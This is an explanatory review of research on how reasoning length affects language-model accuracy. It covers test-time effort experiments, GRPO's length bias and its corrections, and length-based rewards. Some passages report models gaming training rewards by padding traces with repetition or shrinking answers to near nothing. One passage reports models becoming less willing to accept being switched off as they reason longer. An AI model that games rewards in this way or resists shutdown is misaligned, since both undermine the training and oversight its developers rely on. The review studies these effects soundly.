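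Ghosal and colleagues tested whether answers became more varied by sampling several after each "Wait" and measuring their entropy, which is higher when the answers disagree more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 6,136. On MATH-500, accuracy was 83.2% without any added "Wait". It rose by 1.5 points as entropy increased slightly, but fell to 78.3% when entropy was much higher.

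This explains the fall in accuracy better than the rise. When a model gets 82% of GSM8K questions right, its answers to most of them are already centred on the correct one, and under the bell-curve argument more variety should hurt accuracy on those questions. GSM8K answers are numbers, so random variation would rarely produce the right one. For accuracy to rise by five points, more answers must have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The most likely reason is that the model corrected some of its own mistakes, as s1-32B did with "raspberry". Whatever the cause, a user who receives one answer is more likely to get a correct one.

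Ghosal and colleagues also compared two ways of using about 16,000 tokens per question. Forcing the smallest model to produce one long trace lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 11.8 points, while generating several separate traces and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1 points. The models have at most 8 billion parameters and all come from one family, so accuracy may peak at a very different point in larger models.

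### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, so the results concern particular weaknesses rather than reasoning in general.

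They used two set-ups. In the controlled one, they asked for a given amount of reasoning, using OpenAI's effort settings or, for other models, a token budget with a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". In the natural one, they mentioned no budget, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The natural set-up again compares freely written answers to the same question, so confusion may again be what made some answers longer.

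The simplest task gives the model two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits it has. Irrelevant probability statements or pieces of Python code come between the objects and the question. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered 2 with little or no reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code. In the traces, the models' reasoning follows the distractions, turns to the simple answer, and then returns to the distractions.

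Other models reacted differently. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when the researchers let the model set its own length. It showed no such fall when they controlled its reasoning budget, so confusion probably caused both the length and the errors in the uncontrolled answers. With code as the distraction, o3 did better as its effort setting rose.

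The wording of a question could also mislead o3. One variant imitates the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance of a shared birthday. It describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tended to recognise the famous problem and start solving it. Adding more distractions improved o3's accuracy, apparently by making the paradox harder to recognise.

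A more realistic task asks the model to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they got worse. Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning on the same task. Giving Claude Opus 4 a few examples of students with their real grades largely fixed the problem, so the harm came from longer reasoning without data to check it against.

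The last main task uses logic grids, which involve working out who has which job, pet or position from a list of clues. Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse in their longer natural answers, where they often tested one hypothesis after another and second-guessed correct deductions. In the controlled set-up, DeepSeek-R1 got worse, Claude Opus 4's performance rose, fell and recovered, and o3 improved on the largest grids, the only ones without distracting clues. Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may discourage aimless exploration. It is at least as likely that the natural set-up exaggerates the harm by grouping the confused attempts together.

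More reasoning can also change a model's answers about itself. When asked whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time without reasoning and 47% with the most reasoning. The figure for o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed. The test measures only which written option a model chooses. Claude Sonnet 4 also often questioned whether the preferences it described were real.

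### Facts the model doesn't know

Longer reasoning cannot give a model a fact it never learned, such as a stranger's date of birth. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to outside sources. They varied the effort setting, the token budget or the number of times they added "Wait", depending on the model.

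Accuracy rose consistently in only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because small budgets had cut their reasoning short. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort but nothing more at high effort, though its traces more than doubled in length.

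Errors often increased when models thought longer. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only if they were sure, and counted wrong answers separately from refusals. Raising the effort setting mainly changed how willing GPT-OSS-20B and Grok-3 mini were to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points with more effort. It had declined to answer 95% of the newly wrong questions at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with more effort, but for 93% of the questions it stopped getting wrong, it gave no answer instead.

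In one trace, GPT-OSS-20B starts with "maybe in 2005", and its wording becomes more confident as it invents supporting details. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers appear on average 17% of the way through longer traces, compared with 46% for shorter ones. But the longer traces had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer typically came after about three times as many tokens, and the text defending it grew even more.

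They also give a theoretical reason for the flat results. If nothing in a question hints at the answer, the trace can contain only information that was already in the model, so there is a limit to what more reasoning can achieve. The argument doesn't show that a short trace is enough to reach that limit. A longer search might find a fact that the model stored but couldn't immediately retrieve, and the early gains for GPT-5 may have come from this.

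Extra effort can also fail to help with questions about what people believe and intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that higher effort made no significant difference on two simpler tests of this kind, and that long reasoning hurt performance when the questions became complex.

### Puzzles on which models write less as they fail

The experiments described so far vary the effort and keep the questions fixed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-debated paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead kept the limit at 64,000 tokens and made puzzles gradually harder to see how many tokens models would use.

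One puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles.

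Reasoning models wrote more as puzzles got harder, until accuracy approached zero. After that they wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the drop as a basic limit on how well these models can use more reasoning. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that they failed at carrying out the steps and not only at finding a plan.

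Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the experiment. Another of the puzzles, ferrying pairs of people across a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers counted every failure as an error. Lawsen also points out that listing the Tower of Hanoi moves takes about 10 tokens each, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But eight disks need only about 2,600, and the models were already failing at around that size. Lawsen attributes this to models choosing to abbreviate long lists, and cites an output that stops "to avoid making this too long".

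When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens. Listing the moves would take over 300,000. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the program is so well known that a model could have memorised it. Even so, the number of tokens needed to solve a problem depends on the form of answer requested.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the model never had to write a long list. It still started to fail at around eight disks, which means output length can't be the whole explanation. On the river puzzle, however, it reliably solved versions with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It used the most tokens and had the least success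 on a version with only five pairs and a boat that holds three.

Total token use also fell on the harder Tower of Hanoi puzzles in this experiment, but partly because an early mistake ended the attempt. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore prefer to count tokens per request. When they had two copies of the model solve the puzzle together, token use stayed high even when the copies failed, because they often moved disks back and forth indefinitely. So a failing model can write very little or a lot, depending on the set-up. These are all 2025 models, and the point at which they fail is weak evidence of where current models would.

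### What a budget experiment measures

Because researchers choose the setting, they can attribute a difference in accuracy between two settings to the setting itself. Attributing it to the number of tokens also requires assuming that the setting affects accuracy only by changing that number. This assumption fails in the experiments with factual questions, where higher effort also changed how often models attempted an answer. It may also fail in the fruit-counting task, because telling a model to "ultrathink" about an apple and an orange suggests that there is a catch.

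Muennighoff and colleagues came close to testing the assumption directly. They twice stopped s1-32B from finishing, and varied only the text they added each time. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Added text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
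| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Making the model continue without adding text lowered accuracy on two of the three tests. Adding a single word removed most or all of that loss, and on GPQA Diamond turned it into a gain. The differences on the AIME and GPQA Diamond come to only a few questions, and the traces may not have been equally long. But the results suggest, as did the comparison of answers with the same plan, that the effect of continuing depends on what the model does with the extra tokens.

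The same model can give opposite results depending on how researchers vary the length of its reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME rose with length when Muennighoff and colleagues used budget forcing. When they instead sampled traces repeatedly until one fitted under a token limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 tokens to 16,000. They suspect, as Wang and colleagues later argued, that long traces are often attempts to recover from a mistake. On one problem, the trace that fitted under 4,000 tokens went straight to the correct method, while the one that fitted under 8,000 backtracked repeatedly and got the wrong answer.

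An effort curve is therefore a good guide for someone using the same setting on the same model for similar questions, but a poor guide to what would happen if a developer lengthened traces in some other way, such as by rewarding length in training.

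## How answers grow when training rewards only correctness

DeepSeek never rewarded R1-Zero for length, and took the growth of the model's answers during training as a sign of more thinking. In 2025, other researchers suggested that the formula for turning rewards into changes to the model might be another cause. The formula discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so it can lengthen answers without improving the reasoning.

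### How GRPO spreads a reward over an answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method its researchers had introduced in 2024. It uses the group scoring described earlier, in which an answer's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets that same advantage. With $G$ answers in the group, training changes the model so as to increase

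$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$L_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated model gives to token $t$ divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. The clip function removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch of answers can't change the model too much. Inside the band, training pushes the log-probability of each token up or down with a strength of about $A_i/(GL_i)$.

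The length bias comes from dividing by $L_i$, the answer's length in tokens. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantages when $k$ of $G$ answers are right as $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for each right answer and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for each wrong one. If one of four answers is right, these are +1.73 and −0.58. If we leave out the factor $1/G$, which is the same for every answer, training pushes down each token of a 500-token wrong answer with a strength of 0.00115, and each token of a 5,000-token wrong answer with a strength of only 0.000115.

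An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so GRPO in effect penalises the longer wrong answer a tenth as much as the short one. Over many updates, probability moves from short wrong answers to long ones. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones, because it raises the probability of each of their tokens more strongly.

### Where the division came from

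Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found the bias by going back to what training is supposed to increase, the expected reward. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's weights, is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(o_t)\right]$$

where $\pi(o_t)$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it, and $b$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on the token. The baseline has no effect on average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting the group's mean reward is therefore legitimate, but nothing in the formula divides by the answer's length or by the standard deviation.

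Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different distortion by giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one is right, it is 0.24, so that question gets about twice as much weight.

The length bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source code bases for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method whose published formula doesn't divide by answer length, and found that all five do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length. Two of the five belong to projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length with PPO, so those reproductions don't rule out the bias as a cause.

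### What the correction changed

Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions and uses a constant, such as the token limit, in place of the answer's length. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that had learned only to continue text, on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With both methods, answers at first grew as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference.

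So the correction removed some of the growth but not all of it, and the part it removed had not been raising accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME with at most 3,000 tokens per answer. R1-Distill-7B scored 10.0% under that limit and 33.3% when allowed 8,000. The comparison doesn't include the same model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it is weak evidence about the correction's effect, but it does show that a model can learn to solve hard problems in far fewer tokens than the distilled models use.

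### Reflection was there before training

Researchers often attributed R1-Zero's longer answers to the emergence of reflection, such as rechecking a step or trying another method. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero, on 500 MATH questions and found that it already reflected fairly often. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

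R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, so training did increase reflection. Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection went with better answers, using questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts. They sampled 100 answers to each question and compared those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

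This compares freely written answers to the same question, so it has the same weakness as the earlier comparisons. A model may recheck its work mainly when an attempt is going badly, which would hide any benefit of rechecking. Liu and colleagues also accept that reflection may help during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

### Wrong answers and the growth in length

If the bias drives the growth, training only on right answers should stop it. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to imitate its own right answers, the length of its answers stayed about the same. When they also trained it to make wrong answers less likely, wrong answers got shorter at first and then grew substantially, as they did under GRPO, while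 right answers grew only slightly.

Samineni and colleagues conclude that growth in length comes from the training formula and not from learning to reason. But the runs with longer answers also solved more puzzles. The model trained on right answers alone solved 53.6%, compared with 65.9% when training included wrong answers and 71.4% under GRPO. A smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did better when trained on right answers alone, solving 44.0% compared with about 38% under the other two methods.

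A model can learn a great deal from wrong answers. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-1.5B with GRPO using only the updates from wrong answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.8% to 35.0%, close to the 36.4% from using all the updates. Using only right answers gave 34.0%. When the researchers limited the models to about 8,000 tokens, the one trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 points and the one trained on right answers lost 3.8. The larger drop fits the idea that learning from wrong answers encourages length, but leaving them out to keep answers short could lower accuracy.

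Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the bias was not the only cause of R1-Zero's longer answers. Wrong answers on the MATH questions grew from an average of 1,039 characters in the base model to 8,206 in R1-Zero. Right answers also grew about eightfold, from 621 characters to 4,965, although the division by length should have made them shorter. Part of their growth may have come from R1-Zero getting harder questions right, since these tend to need more working. The rest could be useful reasoning, or a tendency to write at length that spread from wrong answers to right ones.

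### DAPO weights every token equally

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training recipe that changes the averaging in a different way. It adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides by their total number:

$$\frac{1}{L_1+\dots+L_G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}(\dots)$$

Suppose the right answer in a group of four has 500 tokens and the wrong ones have 500, 2,000 and 5,000. The table gives the push on each token in thousandths, again leaving out $1/G$. For Dr. GRPO the constant is 2,000. Changing it would scale every value in that column equally, so only comparisons within a column matter.

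| Answer | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | +3.46 | +0.87 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1.15 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.12 | −0.29 | −0.13 |

The DAPO team noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, and blamed GRPO's averaging for failing to penalise it. They report that averaging over tokens instead made length grow in a healthier way and training more stable. The change raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME only from 41% to 42%, while all the changes in their recipe together raised it from 30% to 50%.

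*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the reverse, with token averaging consistently producing longer answers than GRPO, though not necessarily more accurate ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to suspect token averaging if answers gradually get longer while accuracy stays flat. It recommends the per-answer averaging that Liu and colleagues wanted to remove.

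Huang and colleagues explain how both rules can cause problems. GRPO always gives right and wrong answers equal total push, while under token averaging each side's total also depends on its average length. In the example, wrong answers average 2,500 tokens and the right one has 500, so the wrong side gets five times the total push. Huang and colleagues call this a bias, but by Liu and colleagues' derivation, the gradient of the expected reward has the same imbalance, so it may be better described as a source of instability than as an error.

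In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, neither rule was consistently better. They trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. Token averaging had the higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but never by more than 1.4 points. By the end of training, per-answer averaging was ahead in three of the four. Token averaging tended to help when answers varied widely in length, and to be less stable when right and wrong answers had very different lengths.

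### When the same kind of training shortens answers

Training on correctness can also make answers shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO on questions about sound gave shorter and shorter answers until they had almost no length, apparently because it could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning.

*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO makes answers longer only when the right answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones. On this view, training amplifies whatever relation between length and correctness the model already has, and the model can't increase its reward through length alone.

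The *Cliff* argument adds up the advantages of all the tokens in a group. In the example, the sum is 500 × 1.73 − 7,500 × 0.58, which is strongly negative, so the model should write less. This sum fits training that weights tokens equally, as DAPO and Dr. GRPO do. If each token's advantage is first divided by the length of its answer, the sum is zero for every group, so it can't reveal the preference for longer answers among the wrong ones. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the length bias in GRPO's original formula.

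The rule also helps explain why a model's starting point matters. In the small distilled models studied earlier, longer answers to the same question were mostly worse, so training should shorten them. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) found that a model they had first trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces kept getting more accurate under reinforcement learning while the length of its answers fluctuated or fell. A model that started with shorter traces wrote longer answers as it improved.

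The clipping method can also affect whether answers get longer or shorter. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps the division by length but computes a single probability ratio for the whole answer. If that ratio falls outside the permitted range, the whole answer is dropped from the update. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a study from the Chinese company Meituan, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything else the same. The model's answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

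Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to which answers each method discards. Developers often set the upper edge of the band further out than the lower one, so GSPO discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them. In GRPO, right and wrong answers roughly balance, so the team considers its length bias "not very significant", a much milder verdict than that of the researchers who discovered it. The training questions also mattered. With GSPO, answers became much shorter on a mixed set of science and diagram questions, but grew longer when the team added harder mathematics problems.

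Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by the answer's length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. The table compares the two methods on text-only models.

| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| | Accuracy on four benchmarks | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Average tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| | Accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

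Here, removing a length bias made answers longer and more accurate, whereas Dr. GRPO had shortened wrong answers without changing accuracy. The reward in these runs also included a small penalty for answers close to the token limit. The accuracy figures are much better evidence of greater capability than the faster growth in length, which Liu, Yin and colleagues treat as a sign of capability in itself.

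### Longer answers to questions the model can already solve

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, studied growth in answers to questions where it should be least useful, those for which all of a model's sampled answers were right at the start of training. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO makes no update for that question. Yet the answers to these questions got longer during training, as did answers to easy questions from a separate test set that the model never trained on.

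Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. For over half of the problems in each set, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong. These problems provide no direct signal about correctness or length, so any change in the answers to them must come from training on other problems.

To trace the change, Wu, Chen and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new attempt. These words became more frequent on both hard and easy questions, especially the hard ones, and answers grew longer as they did. The researchers argue that hard questions teach the model to hesitate and check, and that the habit spreads to questions that don't need it because the same network answers them all. In the pencil sum, for example, the model would restate the question several times after working out 236.

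Easy questions are the clearest case of answers growing longer without becoming more accurate, since the model had no errors left to correct. But this doesn't show that the growth on hard questions was wasteful. The extra words on easy questions could have carried over from useful checks on hard ones, or from long wrong answers, which the GRPO per-answer averaging used in training barely discouraged.

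Wu, Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the excess length. When all 32 answers to a question were right, they cut off any that was more than three standard deviations longer than the average. A cut answer usually has no final result, so it counts as wrong. If one of the 32 fails, its advantage is −5.57, while each of the others gets +0.18. Although the method affected only about 0.5% of answers, R1-Distill-1.5B went from 15,498 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME to 3,342, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%.

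Further reinforcement learning would have produced part of the rise in accuracy anyway, and the model was trained under a limit of 4,000 tokens, which favours short answers. The 7-billion-parameter model allows a fairer comparison. After training with the DAPO recipe, it scored 57.6% with 9,983 tokens per answer. After training with the new method and a limit of 8,000 tokens, it scored 62.6% with 4,903 tokens per answer. The two recipes differ in several ways, but at least half of the DAPO-trained model's tokens were not necessary for its accuracy.

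### STILL-3-Zero grew longer and much better

The best evidence that longer answers can be useful comes from runs in which a weak model becomes a strong one. Chen, Min and colleagues trained STILL-3-Zero-32B from the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 90,000 problems, with no reasoning traces to imitate. Its answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 2.08% to 37.08%, and both length and accuracy were still rising when training stopped. An averaging artefact could lengthen answers, but it couldn't by itself raise accuracy this much.

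In one example, the trained model's longer trace includes steps that the base model never reached. The problem asks for the smallest positive $a$ for which all the roots of $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1 = 0$ are real. The base model wrongly rules out −1 as a root, then writes down a condition for real roots and stops before solving it. The trained model goes through the possible signs of the roots, derives a lower bound for the case where all three are negative, and checks whether a smaller value could work. It gives the correct answer, 3.

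Chen, Min and colleagues nevertheless describe length as "a consequence, not a cause" of the improvement, and accuracy mostly fell in separate runs that explicitly rewarded length. They also found that how much answers grow depends on factors unrelated to how much the model learns. Qwen2.5-7B trained with a detailed prompt about how to reason became about as accurate as with a short prompt, but wrote shorter answers.

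The STILL-3-Zero run doesn't show how much of the growth was necessary, because the researchers didn't repeat it with a different averaging rule. The run used veRL, one of the code bases in which Liu and colleagues found the division by length, so the bias may have added to the growth. As in R1-Zero, words such as "wait" and "verify" already appeared in the base model's answers and became more common with training.

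### Separating useful growth from an artefact

The most direct test is to repeat a training run, changing only the averaging rule. If answers get shorter but accuracy stays the same, as with Dr. GRPO, the lost tokens were mostly an artefact of the original rule. If accuracy falls too, those tokens probably helped the model answer correctly, though the new rule may also have changed what the model learned in other ways.

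That second possibility makes it hard to interpret runs in which length and accuracy rise together. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a new way of assigning credit to tokens improved accuracy and raised the average answer from 1,208 tokens to 3,275 in one family of models. The largest gains came where the GRPO version's answers had become unusually short. Separating the two effects would take a GRPO run matched for length or trained for longer, as the paper notes, and LUSPO's gains need the same control.

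It also helps to follow a fixed set of questions through training and record the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. Otherwise, the average length of right answers can rise just because the model has begun to solve harder questions. *R²PO* (2026) includes a small measurement of this kind on 100 GSM8K questions. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while right ones had stayed at 212. The length bias would produce this pattern, but the effect is tiny, and the questions in each group could still have changed.

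*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared runs that shared a set-up but had length penalties of different strengths. For two Qwen3 models, every run used DAPO's token averaging, so GRPO's division by length can't explain their results. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base ended up writing over 12,000 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME and got 19.5% right. The best run with a penalty wrote about 6,600 tokens per answer and got 24.7% right. Answers can therefore grow past the most accurate length even without GRPO's division by length. Qwen3-1.7B, however, did as well without a penalty as with the best one.

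However, Nohara and colleagues found a benefit to the extra length when they sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. With longer training traces, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. Individual attempts differed from the most common answer more often. Ghosal and colleagues had seen a similar scatter when they forced trained models to keep reasoning, though their explanation assumed that the typical answer got no better. A user who takes a majority vote over many attempts could benefit from longer answers even when they make a single attempt less reliable.

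## Training that rewards or penalises length directly

Researchers can test length as a target by adding a term to the training reward that rises or falls with the number of tokens. The precedent, from chat models, is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which studied training on human preferences in three settings and found that rewards rose mainly because answers got longer. Replacing the learned reward with one that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement from preference training. But a language model judged that improvement, and such judges often favour long answers.

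Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a program can check the final answer and padding can't make a wrong answer pass. Since early 2025, several teams have added length bonuses or penalties to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

### A reward shaped like a cosine

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used length rewards because training without them was unstable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces from an early reasoning model, then rewarded them only for correct answers. Traces grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token window, and accuracy sometimes dropped to almost zero.

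Their remedy was a reward that follows half a cosine wave as the trace gets longer:

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ is the reward at the length limit, with separate values for right and wrong answers. In one set of runs, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 as the trace got longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A trace that hit the limit got −10.

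| Share of the token limit used | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reward was meant to keep right answers short and encourage the model to think longer when it was likely to be wrong. Length and training accuracy became much steadier, and the Llama model did better on benchmarks than with the correctness reward alone.

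But the reward also pays for useless length. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer and $g$ is the cosine factor, which falls from 1 to 0 as the trace gets longer, the expected reward is

$$p(1+g) - 10(1-p)g = p + g(11p - 10)$$

If the model's chance $p$ of answering correctly is below 10/11 (about 91%), a longer trace earns a higher expected reward even if the extra tokens don't improve that chance. On a question the model gets right half the time, lengthening the trace from a quarter of the limit to three quarters raises the expected reward from −3.34 to −0.16.

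Yeo and colleagues saw this kind of padding. With enough training, the model lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which they used as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became rarer. The pressure towards longer traces was strongest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the formula.

They countered this with a repetition penalty. In one set-up, the penalty was 0.05 for each token in any 40-token run that had already occurred in the trace. Traces became shorter and benchmark scores improved. The penalty can detect copying but not paraphrase. The long pencil trace restates its question several times without repeating 40 tokens in a row, so it would incur no penalty.

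The team also tried a reward that rose from 0 to 10 as correct answers got longer, with no reward or penalty for wrong answers. Length grew very rapidly, and some benchmark scores fell because the model became less able to finish within its context window.

### Paying for length or paying for "wait"

When training STILL-3-Zero, Chen, Min and colleagues tried to keep length from outweighing correctness. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. A wrong answer could therefore score at most 0, while every right answer scored more than 1.

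They compared this direct length reward with several less direct ways to encourage length. In one, the model learned only from questions on which its right answers were longer on average than its wrong ones. In another, it learned from the longest right answer and the shortest wrong one. A third left unfinished answers out of training, so that the model wasn't penalised for reaching the length limit. All of these methods gradually lengthened the answers, but the direct reward lengthened them most. Accuracy fell in each case, and the model tended to finish a smaller share of its answers as they grew longer.

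A reward for reasoning words also made answers longer, but without the same loss of accuracy as the other rewards. It was calculated by counting the uses of "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" and dividing by 20, and was capped at 1.

The two rewards also differ in their ceilings, so this comparison can't establish that rewarding reasoning works and rewarding length doesn't. Once every answer in a group contains 20 of the chosen words, they all get the same bonus, which then has no effect on the update. The length reward keeps favouring longer answers until they reach the maximum length. A fair comparison would need a length bonus that also stops increasing early.

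Reasoning words such as "alternatively" are a doubtful training target. In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues varied how much credit tokens written long before the answer received for the final reward. When these tokens received little credit, the model used "alternatively" more often and abandoned its approaches sooner. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, compared with 58.0% in the best run and 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

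### When length is worth as much as a right answer

*To Think or Not to Think*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports the simplest test. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on MATH problems. The reward was 1 point for a right answer plus $L/L_{\max}$, where $L$ is the length in tokens and $L_{\max}$ was 6,144. A trace that reaches the limit without answering therefore earns 1 point. Answering after 3,000 tokens with a 40% chance of being right earns only 0.89 on average, with 0.40 for correctness and 0.49 for length.

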